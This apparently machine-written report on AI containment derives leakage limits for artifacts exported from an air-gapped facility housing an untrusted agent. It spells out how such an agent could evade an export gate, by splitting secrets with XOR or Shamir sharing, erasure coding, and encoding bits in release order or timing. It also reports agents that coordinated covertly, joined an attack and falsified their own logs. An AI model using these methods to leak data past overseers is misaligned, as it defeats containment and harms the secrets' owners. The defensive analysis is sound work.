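# Cumulative leakage accounting for artifacts exported from a contained AI agent

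## What leaves the facility and what counts as leakage

Cumulative leakage accounting measures how much an outsider could learn from all the approved releases of a closed computing facility taken together. In this report, the facility houses an artificial intelligence system that does research for months. The system's results are useful only if they get out, so papers, programs, datasets, figures and trained models leave one at a time, each after a cleaning step. The accounting takes its units from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and much of its bookkeeping from research on data privacy.

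### The facility and its gate

The facility is an air-gapped data centre, or part of one, meaning that it has no network connection to the outside. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and AI models, Thiergart (2025) said that defending against a determined nation state may require steps such as air-gapping. She also argued that operators should treat the AI systems inside as a new type of insider threat, because these systems may act with a degree of autonomy that insider security has never had to handle.

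The facility houses one or more AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks with tools such as a code interpreter. The agents are contained, meaning that they affect the outside only through what the operators let out. They read internal documents, run experiments and draft papers. Anything they produce for use outside is an artifact, and every artifact leaves through a single controlled point, the export gate, where people or programs approve it, refuse it or sanitize it first. Sanitization removes information that the artifact should not carry and keeps its intended content. For example, a gate might strip the metadata from a document, reformat source code to a fixed style or redraw a figure from its data.

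*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) describes a related design in which the agent runs in one virtual machine and a second, hardware-isolated virtual machine handles all of its file and network operations. The design assumes that the agent may be malicious from the start. The mediator checks requests against a policy and logs them, but it does not clean artifacts. The paper acknowledges that the design cannot establish the intent behind a permitted action or eliminate every covert channel, which is a way of signalling through something not built for communication. An export gate has the same two gaps. Publishing an approved paper is a permitted action, but the paper may still carry other information.

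The outside reader is anyone or anything beyond the gate that collects the exports and tries to recover information from them. It could be a competitor, an intelligence service or another copy of the same model. The safe assumption is that this reader keeps every export and can compare the first with the last. The transcript is everything the reader observes over the whole period, including the artifacts and their order, timing and number.

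Papers define the transcript differently. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines it as everything a cloud server receives from a user's device while the two produce an answer together, and treats timing separately. An account covering months of exports has to include timing, because an agent with any say over when it submits a paper could signal with the date. *Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) studies a repeatedly updated model and counts every visible diagnostic and control signal toward leakage, as well as each released model. By the same logic, a refusal at the gate counts as an observation if outsiders can see it.

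### Disclosure and messages

The payload is the information that must not get out. In a disclosure, the payload is a secret that already exists inside the facility, such as a cryptographic key, an unpublished method, or a model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves). In a message, the payload is something the agent composes for someone outside, such as an instruction to another AI system or a description of how the gate works.

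An agent can disclose information without intending to. An agent that has read a key may paste it into an example configuration file, and one that knows an unpublished training method may choose settings for a public experiment that reveal it. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of leak in a setup where a small model on the user's device reads a private document and drafts text for a larger cloud model, which is given the question but not the document. They planted a random six-digit account code in the document and asked for it. The cloud model rejected drafts that did not fit its own predictions, so the code never appeared in an answer. But in 5 of 48 sessions, all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. The small model was only answering the user's question, and an auditor who read the answers would not have noticed the leak.

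The evidence on how unplanned disclosure develops over time covers only short periods. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), agents held partly scripted conversations of up to 20 turns, and mean cumulative disclosure through what the paper classes as behavioural channels rose from 0.020 at the first turn to 0.321 at the last. Most of the rise came early. Of 311 first-time disclosures across 970 runs, 188 fell between the first and third turns and 69 in the final ten. The paper reports no sustained accumulation. Twenty turns of conversation are weak evidence about six months of publishing, but the result is consistent with a careless agent disclosing what it is going to disclose fairly soon. An agent that leaks on purpose has no reason to follow that curve and could leak at a low, steady rate for as long as the exports continue.

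A message requires more, because the agent has to choose the content, encode it in a feature that will survive sanitization of the artifact, and count on a reader who knows the code or can guess it. Someone who doubts that current systems pursue a hidden aim consistently for months may reasonably think this unlikely. Agreeing on a code looks like the hardest part, since the agent cannot talk to its reader beforehand, although a second copy of the same model might guess which convention the first would pick. In a mixed case, the agent deliberately encodes a secret it found inside the facility. A cautious operator plans for this too, because the payload has real value and the sender is working against the gate.

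Secrets and messages require different defences. A gate can search every artifact for a key that the operators know, but it cannot search for a message that nobody has seen. Keeping a secret out of the agent's reach prevents its disclosure but does not stop messages. Zamani and colleagues consider a privacy rule that limits what a release reveals about one protected variable. They construct a release that reveals nothing about that variable but carries, in full, other information that is independent of it. Exports can therefore be full of messages even when a valid certificate shows that they reveal nothing about the key.

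### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The standard measures of information go back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon set meaning aside, arguing that what matters to the engineer is that each message is selected from a set of possible messages and the equipment must work for any selection. This approach suits an export gate, whose operators do not know what an agent might try to convey. Shannon measured information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, partly because this matches the intuition that two punched cards hold twice as much as one, even though the number of possible patterns is squared.

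Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before anyone has looked. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives bits, and base e gives nats, which Shannon called natural units. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Yuan and colleagues, who work in nats, calculate the information in a random six-digit code as ln 10⁶, or about 13.8 nats (19.9 bits).

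Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after someone has seen Y. Suppose the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and a published figure shows it correctly nine times in ten. The reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. For a disclosure, X is the secret and Y is the whole transcript. The result can never exceed the entropy of the secret, so nobody can learn more than 256 bits about a 256-bit key however many papers come out.

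Because mutual information is an average, a low figure can hide a bad outcome. For example, if a process publishes an entire six-digit code 29 times in 100 and otherwise publishes nothing relevant, its mutual information with the code is about 4 nats, less than a third of the total. Yuan and colleagues calculate that, in general, if the leakage is at most 4 nats, an adversary's chance of guessing the code is at most 0.34, compared with one in a million without any leak. When any full loss of the secret would be a disaster, the chance of a correct guess is the better measure to use.

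Mutual information can only be calculated from a description of how the artifacts are produced, and an untrusted agent may produce them in any way it likes. The designer therefore uses capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any strategy could achieve. In the simplest case, with no noise, capacity can be found by counting the options. Shannon's teletype has 32 symbols, so each symbol can carry 5 bits. An agent that may draw a figure in any of 32 colour schemes can likewise send 5 bits through that choice alone. This amount falls to zero if the gate redraws every figure in one house scheme, and it shrinks but stays above zero if the gate swaps the scheme at random only some of the time.

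Shannon stressed that capacity is a maximum and that the actual rate depends on the source. Most artifacts from most agents will presumably carry nothing hidden, but capacity is the figure to use when operators cannot rely on that.

### How large the payloads are

Payloads differ so much in size that one export policy can be ample protection for some and useless for others.

| Payload | Size | Bits | Nats |
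|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | one of a million values | about 20 | 13.8 |
| Cryptographic key | 32 bytes | 256 | 177 |
| Two lines of code | 160 characters | at most 1,280 | at most 887 |
| Small fine-tuning adapter | 10 to 200 MB | 80 million to 1.6 billion | 55 million to 1.1 billion |
| Weights of a frontier model | 1 TB or more | 8 trillion or more | 5.5 trillion or more |

A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. The sizes for adapters and full weights are rounded estimates. For example, a trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte. File sizes are also upper limits on information, because a thief can often compress a file, or store each weight less precisely, and still have something useful.

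The weights are roughly 400 billion times as large as the code. Capping a facility's outgoing volume slows the theft of a terabyte but does not protect a secret that fits into three bytes. Discussion of AI security has concentrated on stolen weights, but Thiergart calls algorithmic secrets (the middle of the table) "a much harder payload to secure", because such a secret may be a few lines of code that speed up a rival's research.

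Someone reading the leaked data does not always need the whole payload. Learning 216 bits of a 256-bit key leaves about 1.1 trillion candidates, which a computer can work through if it has a way to test each guess. Learning ten bits of a six-digit code leaves about a thousand. For small secrets, a sensible limit on total leakage is therefore well below the size of the secret.

### The July 2026 incident

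All of this assumes that the gate is the only way out. An incident at the AI developer OpenAI in July 2026 is a reason to test that assumption. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in most of its training and evaluation settings were supposed to remain isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a set of cybersecurity tests. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also describes the communication as unexpected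 in its technical report.

An internal team had noticed an agent exchanging such messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance, and the alert that led OpenAI to the July activity did not come until 19 July. This matters for a contained research facility because a leakage total covers only what passes through the gate. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says that concentrating solely on securing the test environment is a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months.

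In the investigation, agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, so it is reasonable to plan for an agent that tries to mislead a reviewer. The circumstances were unusual, though, because the agents ran with reduced safeguards and most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

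The count of 70,000 messages is not evidence about hidden payloads in exports. It measures traffic among agents on an open board that nobody was sanitizing, and the investigators could sort the messages by topic once they had them. A payload hidden in an export would have to survive a gate that inspects and rewrites each artifact, and the count doesn't show how many bits would get through.

### From one artifact to many months

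If the isolation holds and the gate limits each artifact to a small, known amount of leakage, does that also limit the total leakage over months?

Multiplying a per-artifact leakage limit by the number of artifacts gives a valid limit on total leakage only if the individual limits add. If they do, at one bit per artifact, 256 artifacts could carry a complete 256-bit key, while a terabyte of weights would take eight trillion. Zamani and colleagues show that some limits do not add. In their counterexample, two releases each reveal nothing about a secret bit on their own but together reveal it completely. A gate that measured each release separately would therefore record no leakage.

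*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), a paper on monitoring communication between agents, reaches a matching conclusion about repeated communication: a monitor must check the probability distribution of the entire transcript, not just the messages of each round separately. It adds that the rounds can't be assumed independent when the system adapts or when the private information persists. Both conditions hold in the facility. The key stays the same from January to June, the agent may have a record of everything it has already sent, and the outside reader has kept every artifact. Whether the total leakage has a limit therefore depends on what the gate limits in each artifact and whether that limit accounts for the artifacts already outside.

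## How a payload can be divided among many exports

An agent can split a payload across several exports so that no single export reveals anything about it, but the exports together reveal all of it. The simplest example uses one secret bit and one coin toss.

### One bit in two harmless releases

Let B be a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let R be the result of a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with B. The agent publishes R in one artifact and B XOR R in a later one. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 0 when two bits are the same and 1 when they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

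| B (secret) | R (released first) | B XOR R (released second) | Do the releases match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Suppose a reader has only R and sees a 0. Two rows fit, and B is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the reader learns nothing about B. The same is true if the reader sees a 1, or has only B XOR R. A reader with both artifacts can recover B, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Each release therefore has zero mutual information with B, while the pair has one bit.

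Zamani and colleagues use this counterexample to argue against adding up separate measurements. The gate does count the missing bit if it measures the later release given that the reader already has the earlier one.

R and B XOR R are each a fair coin toss on their own, and each is useless if the gate refuses the other, so the leak cannot be attributed to either artifact alone. The agent can publish R before it knows B. A reviewer who compared R with every secret in the facility that day would find no connection, because none would exist yet.

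Splitting the payload this way doubles its size, though, because the reader needs two bits to recover each bit of the secret. A 256-bit key therefore takes up 512 bits. A gate that limited the total data in each artifact, secret or not, would have counted all 512.

### Threshold secret sharing

The XOR method extends to any number of pieces, but the reader needs all of them, so a single refusal at the gate makes the payload unrecoverable. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a scheme without that weakness, designed to protect cryptographic keys against both loss and theft. It splits a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces leave every possible value of the secret equally likely.

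The scheme relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a quadratic curve. The secret is the polynomial's value at zero, the other coefficients are random, and each piece is its value at a different nonzero point. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p.

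For example, take p = 17, a secret of 6, and a threshold of three pieces out of five. With 3 and 5 as the random coefficients, the polynomial is

q(x) = 6 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17).

| Piece number x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 3x + 5x² | 14 | 32 | 60 | 98 | 146 |
| Piece (remainder after dividing by 17) | 14 | 15 | 9 | 13 | 10 |

A reader with pieces 1, 2 and 3 finds the value at zero by interpolation, the standard method for fitting a polynomial through known points. The result is q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 42 − 45 + 9 = 6. Pieces 2, 3 and 4 give 6 × 15 − 8 × 9 + 3 × 13 = 57, which also leaves a remainder of 6.

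A reader with only pieces 1 and 2 can use the same formula, but it gives the secret only as q(3) − 3. The missing piece, q(3), could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. Because the agent drew the coefficients at random, all 17 values are equally likely, as they were before the reader saw any pieces.

Shamir assumed an opponent who steals some of the pieces. The operators of an export gate are in a stronger position, because every piece passes through the gate and they can keep copies. The scheme gets past the gate only if reviewers judge each artifact separately or do not know how to combine the pieces.

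This method also requires exporting more data than the secret contains, because each piece is as large as the secret. A reader who needs ten pieces has to collect 2,560 bits to recover a 256-bit key, or ten terabytes to recover a terabyte of model weights. An agent with limited export capacity would use this method only for keys and short messages, if at all.

### Why refusals need not destroy the payload

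An agent could use an erasure code to get a payload out even if the gate refuses some of its artifacts. Engineers use these codes to protect files on unreliable disks, adding spare pieces so that the file survives the loss of some. A simple version cuts the payload into halves a and b and adds a third piece, a XOR b. Any two of the three pieces are enough to rebuild the payload, and the total volume grows by half.

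*Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989) gives a general method for splitting a file of length L into n pieces, each of length L/m, so that any m of them can rebuild the file. The pieces have a total length of (n/m) × L, which can be only slightly more than L.

Suppose an agent cuts a 256-bit key into 16 pieces of 16 bits, and the gate refuses each artifact with probability 1/4. If the agent sends each piece once, all 16 arrive only about 1% of the time. If it sends 24 coded pieces instead, any 16 of which are enough to recover the key, the key gets through about 88% of the time. This takes eight more exports and 128 more bits.

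An agent that does not know the refusal rate can use a fountain code, which generates as many new pieces as the agent wants. The reader needs only slightly more than m of them, whichever ones arrive. Refusing a quarter of all exports at random would then lengthen the transfer by about a third. For small secrets, a refusal may achieve even less, because the reader can recover a missing 16-bit piece of an uncoded key by trying all 65,536 values.

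Erasure coding and secret sharing can use the same polynomial. In the example above, 6 was the secret and the agent chose 3 and 5 at random. If all three numbers were data, the same five pieces would carry three times as much, and any three would still recover everything. But each piece would then reveal something about the data, and two together would narrow the 4,913 possible combinations to 17. An agent therefore has to choose between keeping the data hidden from anyone who holds too few pieces and using all the space in the pieces for data.

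Erasure decoding requires the reader to know which pieces are missing. If the gate rewrites an artifact and happens to alter the piece inside it, the reader may not notice. The standard polynomial codes can correct only half as many unnoticed changes as gaps, so the 24-piece version of the key is sure to survive eight refusals but only four such changes. This is a reason to rewrite artifacts as well as refuse some of them.

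Whichever code is used, the reader needs at least 256 bits' worth of surviving pieces to receive 256 bits. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives the corresponding limit for covert channels as the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages.

### What the reader needs to put it back together

The reader must first collect enough pieces, which is easy if the facility publishes everything openly and harder if artifacts go to separate customers who do not share them. How much an incomplete collection reveals depends on the method. If 16 pieces are required, 15 of Shamir's pieces reveal nothing about the secret, but a reader with 15 of the coded 16-bit pieces can find the key by trying at most 65,536 values.

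The reader must also know which artifacts contain a piece, what number each piece has, and what arithmetic combines the pieces. Since the agent cannot settle any of this in advance, it has to rely on a reader who would make the same choices unprompted.

Schroeder de Witt argues that shared background knowledge can reduce how much the agent has to send. His note builds on Lampson's 1973 problem of how to stop a program that handles confidential data from leaking it, for example through the exact amount on a bill. If the agent and the reader both know which fact about a customer would do the most damage, such as whether the person is likely to default on a loan, the agent only has to send one bit, yes or no, and doesn't need to split it across exports.

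This argument comes without experiments. It is convincing about what to send, since a few facts may stand out to anyone who knows the field, but less convincing about how to number and combine dozens of pieces, since many conventions are reasonable and none is the obvious choice.

Experiments on whether language models settle on the same conventions have had mixed results. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off. The other player sees only the light and guesses the animal. The pair wins 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also give up 5 points to show the animal directly, which is the sensible choice when the players have not agreed what the light means.

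Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2 took the same light to mean a dog, so the two models failed when paired. Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues told each model that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had shown the animal in about 75% of cases, but now did so in only about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. The models behaved as though a natural convention existed, but most had no consistent one.

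Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found more agreement. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions and asked them to pick the same answer as someone else. The models often matched or beat human players, and models from one family agreed more than a mixed group did. The models did badly on questions that depended on numerical common sense or culture, and longer reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned elaborately and then chose the first option on a list that the experimenters had shuffled. This habit fails when the sender and the reader see the options in different orders.

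For open-ended writing, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 50 answers from each of 25 models and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after accounting for that, and that different prompting reliably increases variety. Models that produce similar metaphors about time may still number the pieces of a key differently.

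These results suggest that agreement without communication is unreliable, but an outside reader would have an easier task than the guesser in the cat-and-dog game, who gets only one try. The reader can keep testing conventions for as long as it likes. If ten two-way choices are uncertain, it has 1,024 combinations to test, and it can recognise the right one when a key opens something or a message makes sense. Operators should not count on the reader's ignorance of the code as lasting protection.

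### What periodic resets remove and what they leave

Reassembly also requires the sender not to keep sending the same piece. An obvious countermeasure is to wipe the agent's working memory periodically, say every week, and start a fresh instance from the same weights. The new instance does not remember what earlier ones sent.

Resets that erase the agent's memory disrupt secret sharing most. An instance that no longer has R cannot compute a B XOR R that matches the R already published. In Shamir's scheme, pieces combine only if they come from the same polynomial. Shamir recommends changing the polynomial often so that stolen pieces cannot be combined, and a reset has the same effect if the random coefficients existed only in the agent's memory.

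Erasure-coded pieces depend only on the payload, so a fresh instance that can still read the payload can make more of them, but it has no record of which ones were already exported. If each instance picks one of 16 plain pieces at random, the reader needs about 54 exports on average to collect all 16. An agent can reduce repeats by drawing from a much larger set of coded pieces. Shamir notes that 16-bit arithmetic allows up to 64,000 pieces, and 16 random picks from that many would include a repeat about once in 500 attempts. But the reader must then learn each piece's number, which takes about another 16 bits per piece, so the missing record roughly doubles the volume in this case but does not stop the transfer.

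*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) shows that agents with the same decision rule and the same observations need random bits to act differently. Without random bits, every fresh instance in the same situation would send the same piece. Even with randomness, 16 instances that choose independently among 16 pieces with the same probabilities will cover all 16 at most once in about 880,000 attempts. That figure follows from a general limit in Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*.

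Yuan, Fang and colleagues also tested the problem directly by having pairs of agents running the same model collect eight targets without exchanging messages. Ordinary agents succeeded in 96.7% of trials when both had to choose the same target, but in 40.7% when they had to choose different targets. Instances splitting a payload have to do both, because they must agree on the code and export different pieces.

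Labels such as "Leader" and "Follower" did not solve this by themselves. In one version of the task, with randomness turned off, no pair completed a trial that required different targets, with or without labels. But when the researchers gave the agents a reasoning procedure for working out a division of labour from the task and their labels, success rose to 99.3%. Fresh instances in a facility also have visible differences, such as the date or the project they are working on, that could serve as labels. Whether an agent would use them this way without instructions is untested. The agents in this experiment were openly given a shared task, and none of these coordination experiments asked a model to carry a payload through a gate. The July 2026 incident does not answer the question either, because those agents coordinated by writing to one another on a shared message board.

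A reset is also less effective if the facility's files survive it, because a new instance can learn what an earlier one did from notes, drafts, code repositories and copies of published papers. Clearing these files would make the reset more effective but erase much of the research. The outside reader would still have everything already exported, so a reset is no reason to restart the leakage count from zero.

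## Which per-artifact guarantees add up

A reset does not restart the leakage count, so the operators need a single count that runs for months. They must therefore assign each artifact a leakage figure that can be added to the earlier ones. Several plausible ways to measure leakage look alike when one artifact is checked at the gate, but their figures behave very differently when summed.

### Limits on an artifact read alone

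Suppose the gate certifies that each artifact, read on its own, has at most ε bits of mutual information with a secret. K artifacts together can still reveal more than Kε bits. In the XOR pair, each artifact is certified at zero bits, but the two together leak one bit. With Shamir's scheme, every certificate can be zero while the artifacts together leak a whole 256-bit key. Lowering ε does not help, since every certificate in these examples is already at zero.

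Separate measurements can also overcharge. If a paper and its dataset both include the same revealing figure, the sum counts it twice although the reader learns it once. For two releases V₁ and V₂ and a secret S, the exact relation is

I(S; V₁,V₂) = I(S;V₁) + I(S;V₂) + I(V₁;V₂|S) − I(V₁;V₂).

The term I(V₁;V₂|S) measures the information the releases share given the secret, and I(V₁;V₂) measures what they share when the secret is unknown. In the XOR pair, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, so measuring each release separately undercounts the total leakage by one bit. With the copied figure, the first term is zero and the second is positive, so separate measurements overcount the leakage. A gate that checks one artifact at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

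### Charging for what is new

The chain rule for mutual information avoids both errors by measuring each artifact against everything released before it:

I(S; V₁,…,V_K) = I(S;V₁) + I(S;V₂|V₁) + … + I(S;V_K|V₁,…,V_{K−1}).

This is an equality, and it holds even if the agent designs each artifact after studying all the earlier ones. For the XOR pair, the charges are zero for the first release and one bit for the second.

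Zamani and colleagues use the rule to keep a running total. They set a limit e_k on the new information about the secret in release k, given the full visible history, and the sum of these limits bounds what the whole history reveals. Anything computed from published material alone adds nothing to the total. A review article written only from the facility's published papers therefore reveals nothing further about the secret, but if the agent checks a number against internal data while writing it, the article needs its own limit, which counts toward the total. Internal work that never leaves the facility does not count.

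The total depends heavily on how the limits change over time. The table shows the formulas that Zamani and colleagues consider, applied to a first export that may reveal one bit.

| Limit for export k (bits) | Limit for the 100th export | Total after 100 exports | Total after 1,000 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmonic: 1/k | 0.01 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Inverse square: 1/k² | 0.0001 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
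| Geometric: 0.9^(k−1) | 0.00003 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The constant schedule's total grows in proportion to the number of exports. The harmonic total has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly (at most 1 + ln K bits after K exports) that the facility would need about 270 million exports to reach 20 bits, the size of a six-digit code. The geometric total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 bits.

The gate must enforce the limits in these schedules, and limits that fall with each artifact soon become severe. Under the geometric schedule, the 100th paper may reveal only 0.00003 bits about the secret to a reader who has the other 99. Making later artifacts shorter or less important would not ensure that they meet such limits, because one number in a table can hold a six-digit code. Zamani and colleagues make a similar point about model training, where a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment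 to the model) does not guarantee that little information leaks.

The theorem also requires the number of releases to be fixed in advance. If the facility stops publishing when the agent finds something valuable, the date of the last paper leaks information that the theorem doesn't cover. Operators could avoid this problem by fixing the number of release slots beforehand and treating each empty slot as a visible event whose leakage also counts toward the total.

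Finding the charges is harder, because they depend on the agent's strategy, which the operators do not know. They might estimate the charges for an agent that behaves predictably, but a deceptive agent could change its behavior after they collect the estimates. The chain rule adds the charges correctly, but an export gate needs a limit that it can enforce whatever the agent's strategy is.

### Counting permitted forms

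The gate can enforce a limit on the number of forms an artifact may take. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, export i can take at most N_i forms that the reader could tell apart. After K exports there are at most N₁ × N₂ × … × N_K possible transcripts. The mutual information between the transcript and anything else cannot exceed the transcript's entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possibilities. The transcript therefore carries at most

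log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … + log₂ N_K bits.

This proof makes no assumption about the agent's honesty, memory or code. Any way of splitting a payload is a way of choosing among the permitted transcripts, so secret sharing and erasure coding cannot exceed the limit. The limit applies to secrets and messages combined. If it is 40 bits, the agent could send 30 bits of a key and a separate 10-bit message, but it couldn't send 40 bits of each.

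Counting also limits the chance of a lucky guess, which may not be visible in an average. If there are M possible transcripts, a reader has one best guess for each, so at most M values of the secret can be guessed correctly. For a random 256-bit key and a 40-bit total, the chance of guessing the key is at most 2⁴⁰/2²⁵⁶, or one in 2²¹⁶.

*Observer-Quotient Security* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) uses the same count to track leakage about encrypted messages. A message starts with h bits of uncertainty, measured by how hard it is to guess. A leak that can take at most 2^ℓ values removes at most ℓ of those bits, fresh randomness adds bits back, and the total must stay above the level that the encryption needs. In a facility, replacing a cryptographic key supplies the fresh randomness. The new key starts with its full uncertainty, but everything already published still counts as leakage for data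 encrypted under the old key.

Each release in the XOR pair has two permitted forms, so the gate counts two bits in total, although only one leaks. For the five Shamir pieces in the earlier example, each with 17 possible values, it counts 20.4 bits for a 4.1-bit secret. These higher totals reflect real capacity, because the agent could have used the same releases to send two bits, or 20.4 bits, of payload directly.

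The count has to cover the whole transcript, including refusals, order and timing. If an artifact has four permitted versions and outsiders can also see a refusal, it has five outcomes and can carry 2.32 bits instead of 2, since the agent can provoke a refusal on purpose. Ten finished papers can be released in 3,628,800 different orders, so an agent that chooses the order can send 21.8 bits, enough for a six-digit code, even if every paper has only one permitted form. Choosing the hour of release within a week lets it send up to 7.4 more bits per release.

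The gate can remove these charges by choosing the order at random itself, publishing on fixed dates and keeping refusals private. If it does none of this, it must count them toward the total leakage. Alpay and Sarıoğlu prove that giving an observer another channel, such as timing, can make two situations easier to tell apart but never harder. A guarantee proved without timing may therefore fail once timing is visible.

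N_i may also vary with the history. The possible transcripts form a tree, and if the charges along every branch add to at most T bits, the tree has at most 2^T leaves. A gate can allow few bits for early artifacts and more for later ones, or stop when the total is used up. Stopping adds no charge if the visible record alone determines when it happens. If the agent can choose to stop submitting, the gate has to count that choice as an extra outcome.

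The limit is useful only where the gate can keep N_i small. If the gate lets a program vary in 1,000 ways, the program counts as about 10 bits of leakage. A freely written paper has so many possible forms that it could count as more bits than any key contains.

### Credit for noise

When leakage is measured by counting possible outputs, adding noise at the gate does not reduce the measured leakage. If an agent can choose one of 32 colour schemes for a figure, and half the time the gate replaces its choice with one drawn at random, the reader can still see 32 different schemes, so the leakage is still counted as 5 bits.

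Maximal leakage gives some credit for the noise and still adds up. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, define it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Y can multiply the chance of correctly guessing X, or any function of X. When X and Y have finitely many values, it equals

L(X→Y) = log Σ_y max_x P(y|x).

This formula takes the highest probability that any input gives each possible output, adds up these probabilities and takes the logarithm. In the colour example, the reader sees the agent's own choice with probability 33/64. The sum is 32 × 33/64 = 16.5, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 16.5 ≈ 4.04 bits. A reader whose chance of guessing the choice was 1 in 32 now guesses correctly 52% of the time.

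The capacity of the same channel is 1.6 bits, because capacity is an average, while maximal leakage measures how much the reader's best guess improves. The difference is larger for the earlier process that publishes a whole six-digit code 29 times in 100. Its mutual information with the code is 5.8 bits, but its maximal leakage is 18.1 bits out of a possible 19.9. A gate that used maximal leakage would treat this process almost as if it always published the code.

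Makur and Singh list sub-additivity, meaning that the leakage of a combination is at most the sum of its parts, among the known properties of the measure. For an agent that adapts, the parts have to take account of history. The rule follows from the formula above. For two artifacts,

Σ max_x P(y₁|x) P(y₂|x,y₁) ≤ [Σ max_x P(y₁|x)] × [largest value over y₁ of Σ max_x P(y₂|x,y₁)],

where the sum on the left runs over both artifacts and each sum on the right runs over one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The limits therefore add if each later limit holds for every possible history. The XOR pair shows why that condition matters: each release alone has a maximal leakage of zero, but the second has one bit once the reader has seen the first.

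Makur and Singh contribute a tighter bound that applies when someone can map which variables depend on which. They remove one item from the map at a time and subtract a correction from the product above. The proof requires that the second-highest probability that any input gives each output, summed over all outputs, is at most one. An erasure channel, which either delivers a symbol intact or visibly loses it, always meets this condition. The bound could help when engineers know how a dataset feeds into a model and the model into a paper. It is hard to rely on with an untrusted agent, which could introduce connections missing from the map.

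A gate's designer might prefer a guarantee that leakage will be small except on rare occasions. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) shows that such a guarantee can fail after harmless-looking processing. In its example, the secret has four equally likely values and the release has four possible outputs. Nine times in ten, the output raises the probability of any value by a factor of at most 10/9. Otherwise it reveals the secret completely. Merging the outputs into two groups adds no information, but the largest factor is then 6/5 every time, so the guarantee of at most 10/9 with at most a 10% failure rate no longer holds.

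This affects a gate that certifies a draft and then reformats it. Saeidian and colleagues propose measuring the failure rate under the worst possible later processing, so that the guarantee still holds after reformatting.

### Telling two situations apart

Sometimes an outsider wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the facility has trained a new model. The relevant measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions of transcripts with and without the new model are 0.1 apart, a reader who initially considers both cases equally likely can guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

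Alpay and Sarıoğlu prove that these distances add over repeated sessions. If session j changes the distribution by at most ε_j, whatever transcript came before it, the reader's advantage over the whole series is at most ε₁ + … + ε_K. They prove this by switching one session at a time from the first situation to the second. Switching session j changes the distribution by at most ε_j, so the total change is at most the sum. With a limit of 0.001 per export, 100 exports give an advantage of at most 0.1. After 1,000 exports the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible distance, and no longer guarantees anything.

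The limit has to hold after every history because a short trial can miss a delayed leak. Alpay and Sarıoğlu construct a system in which two internal states produce the same first two outputs, but the third output identifies the state with certainty. An agent could likewise learn a secret in January and not use it in an artifact until June.

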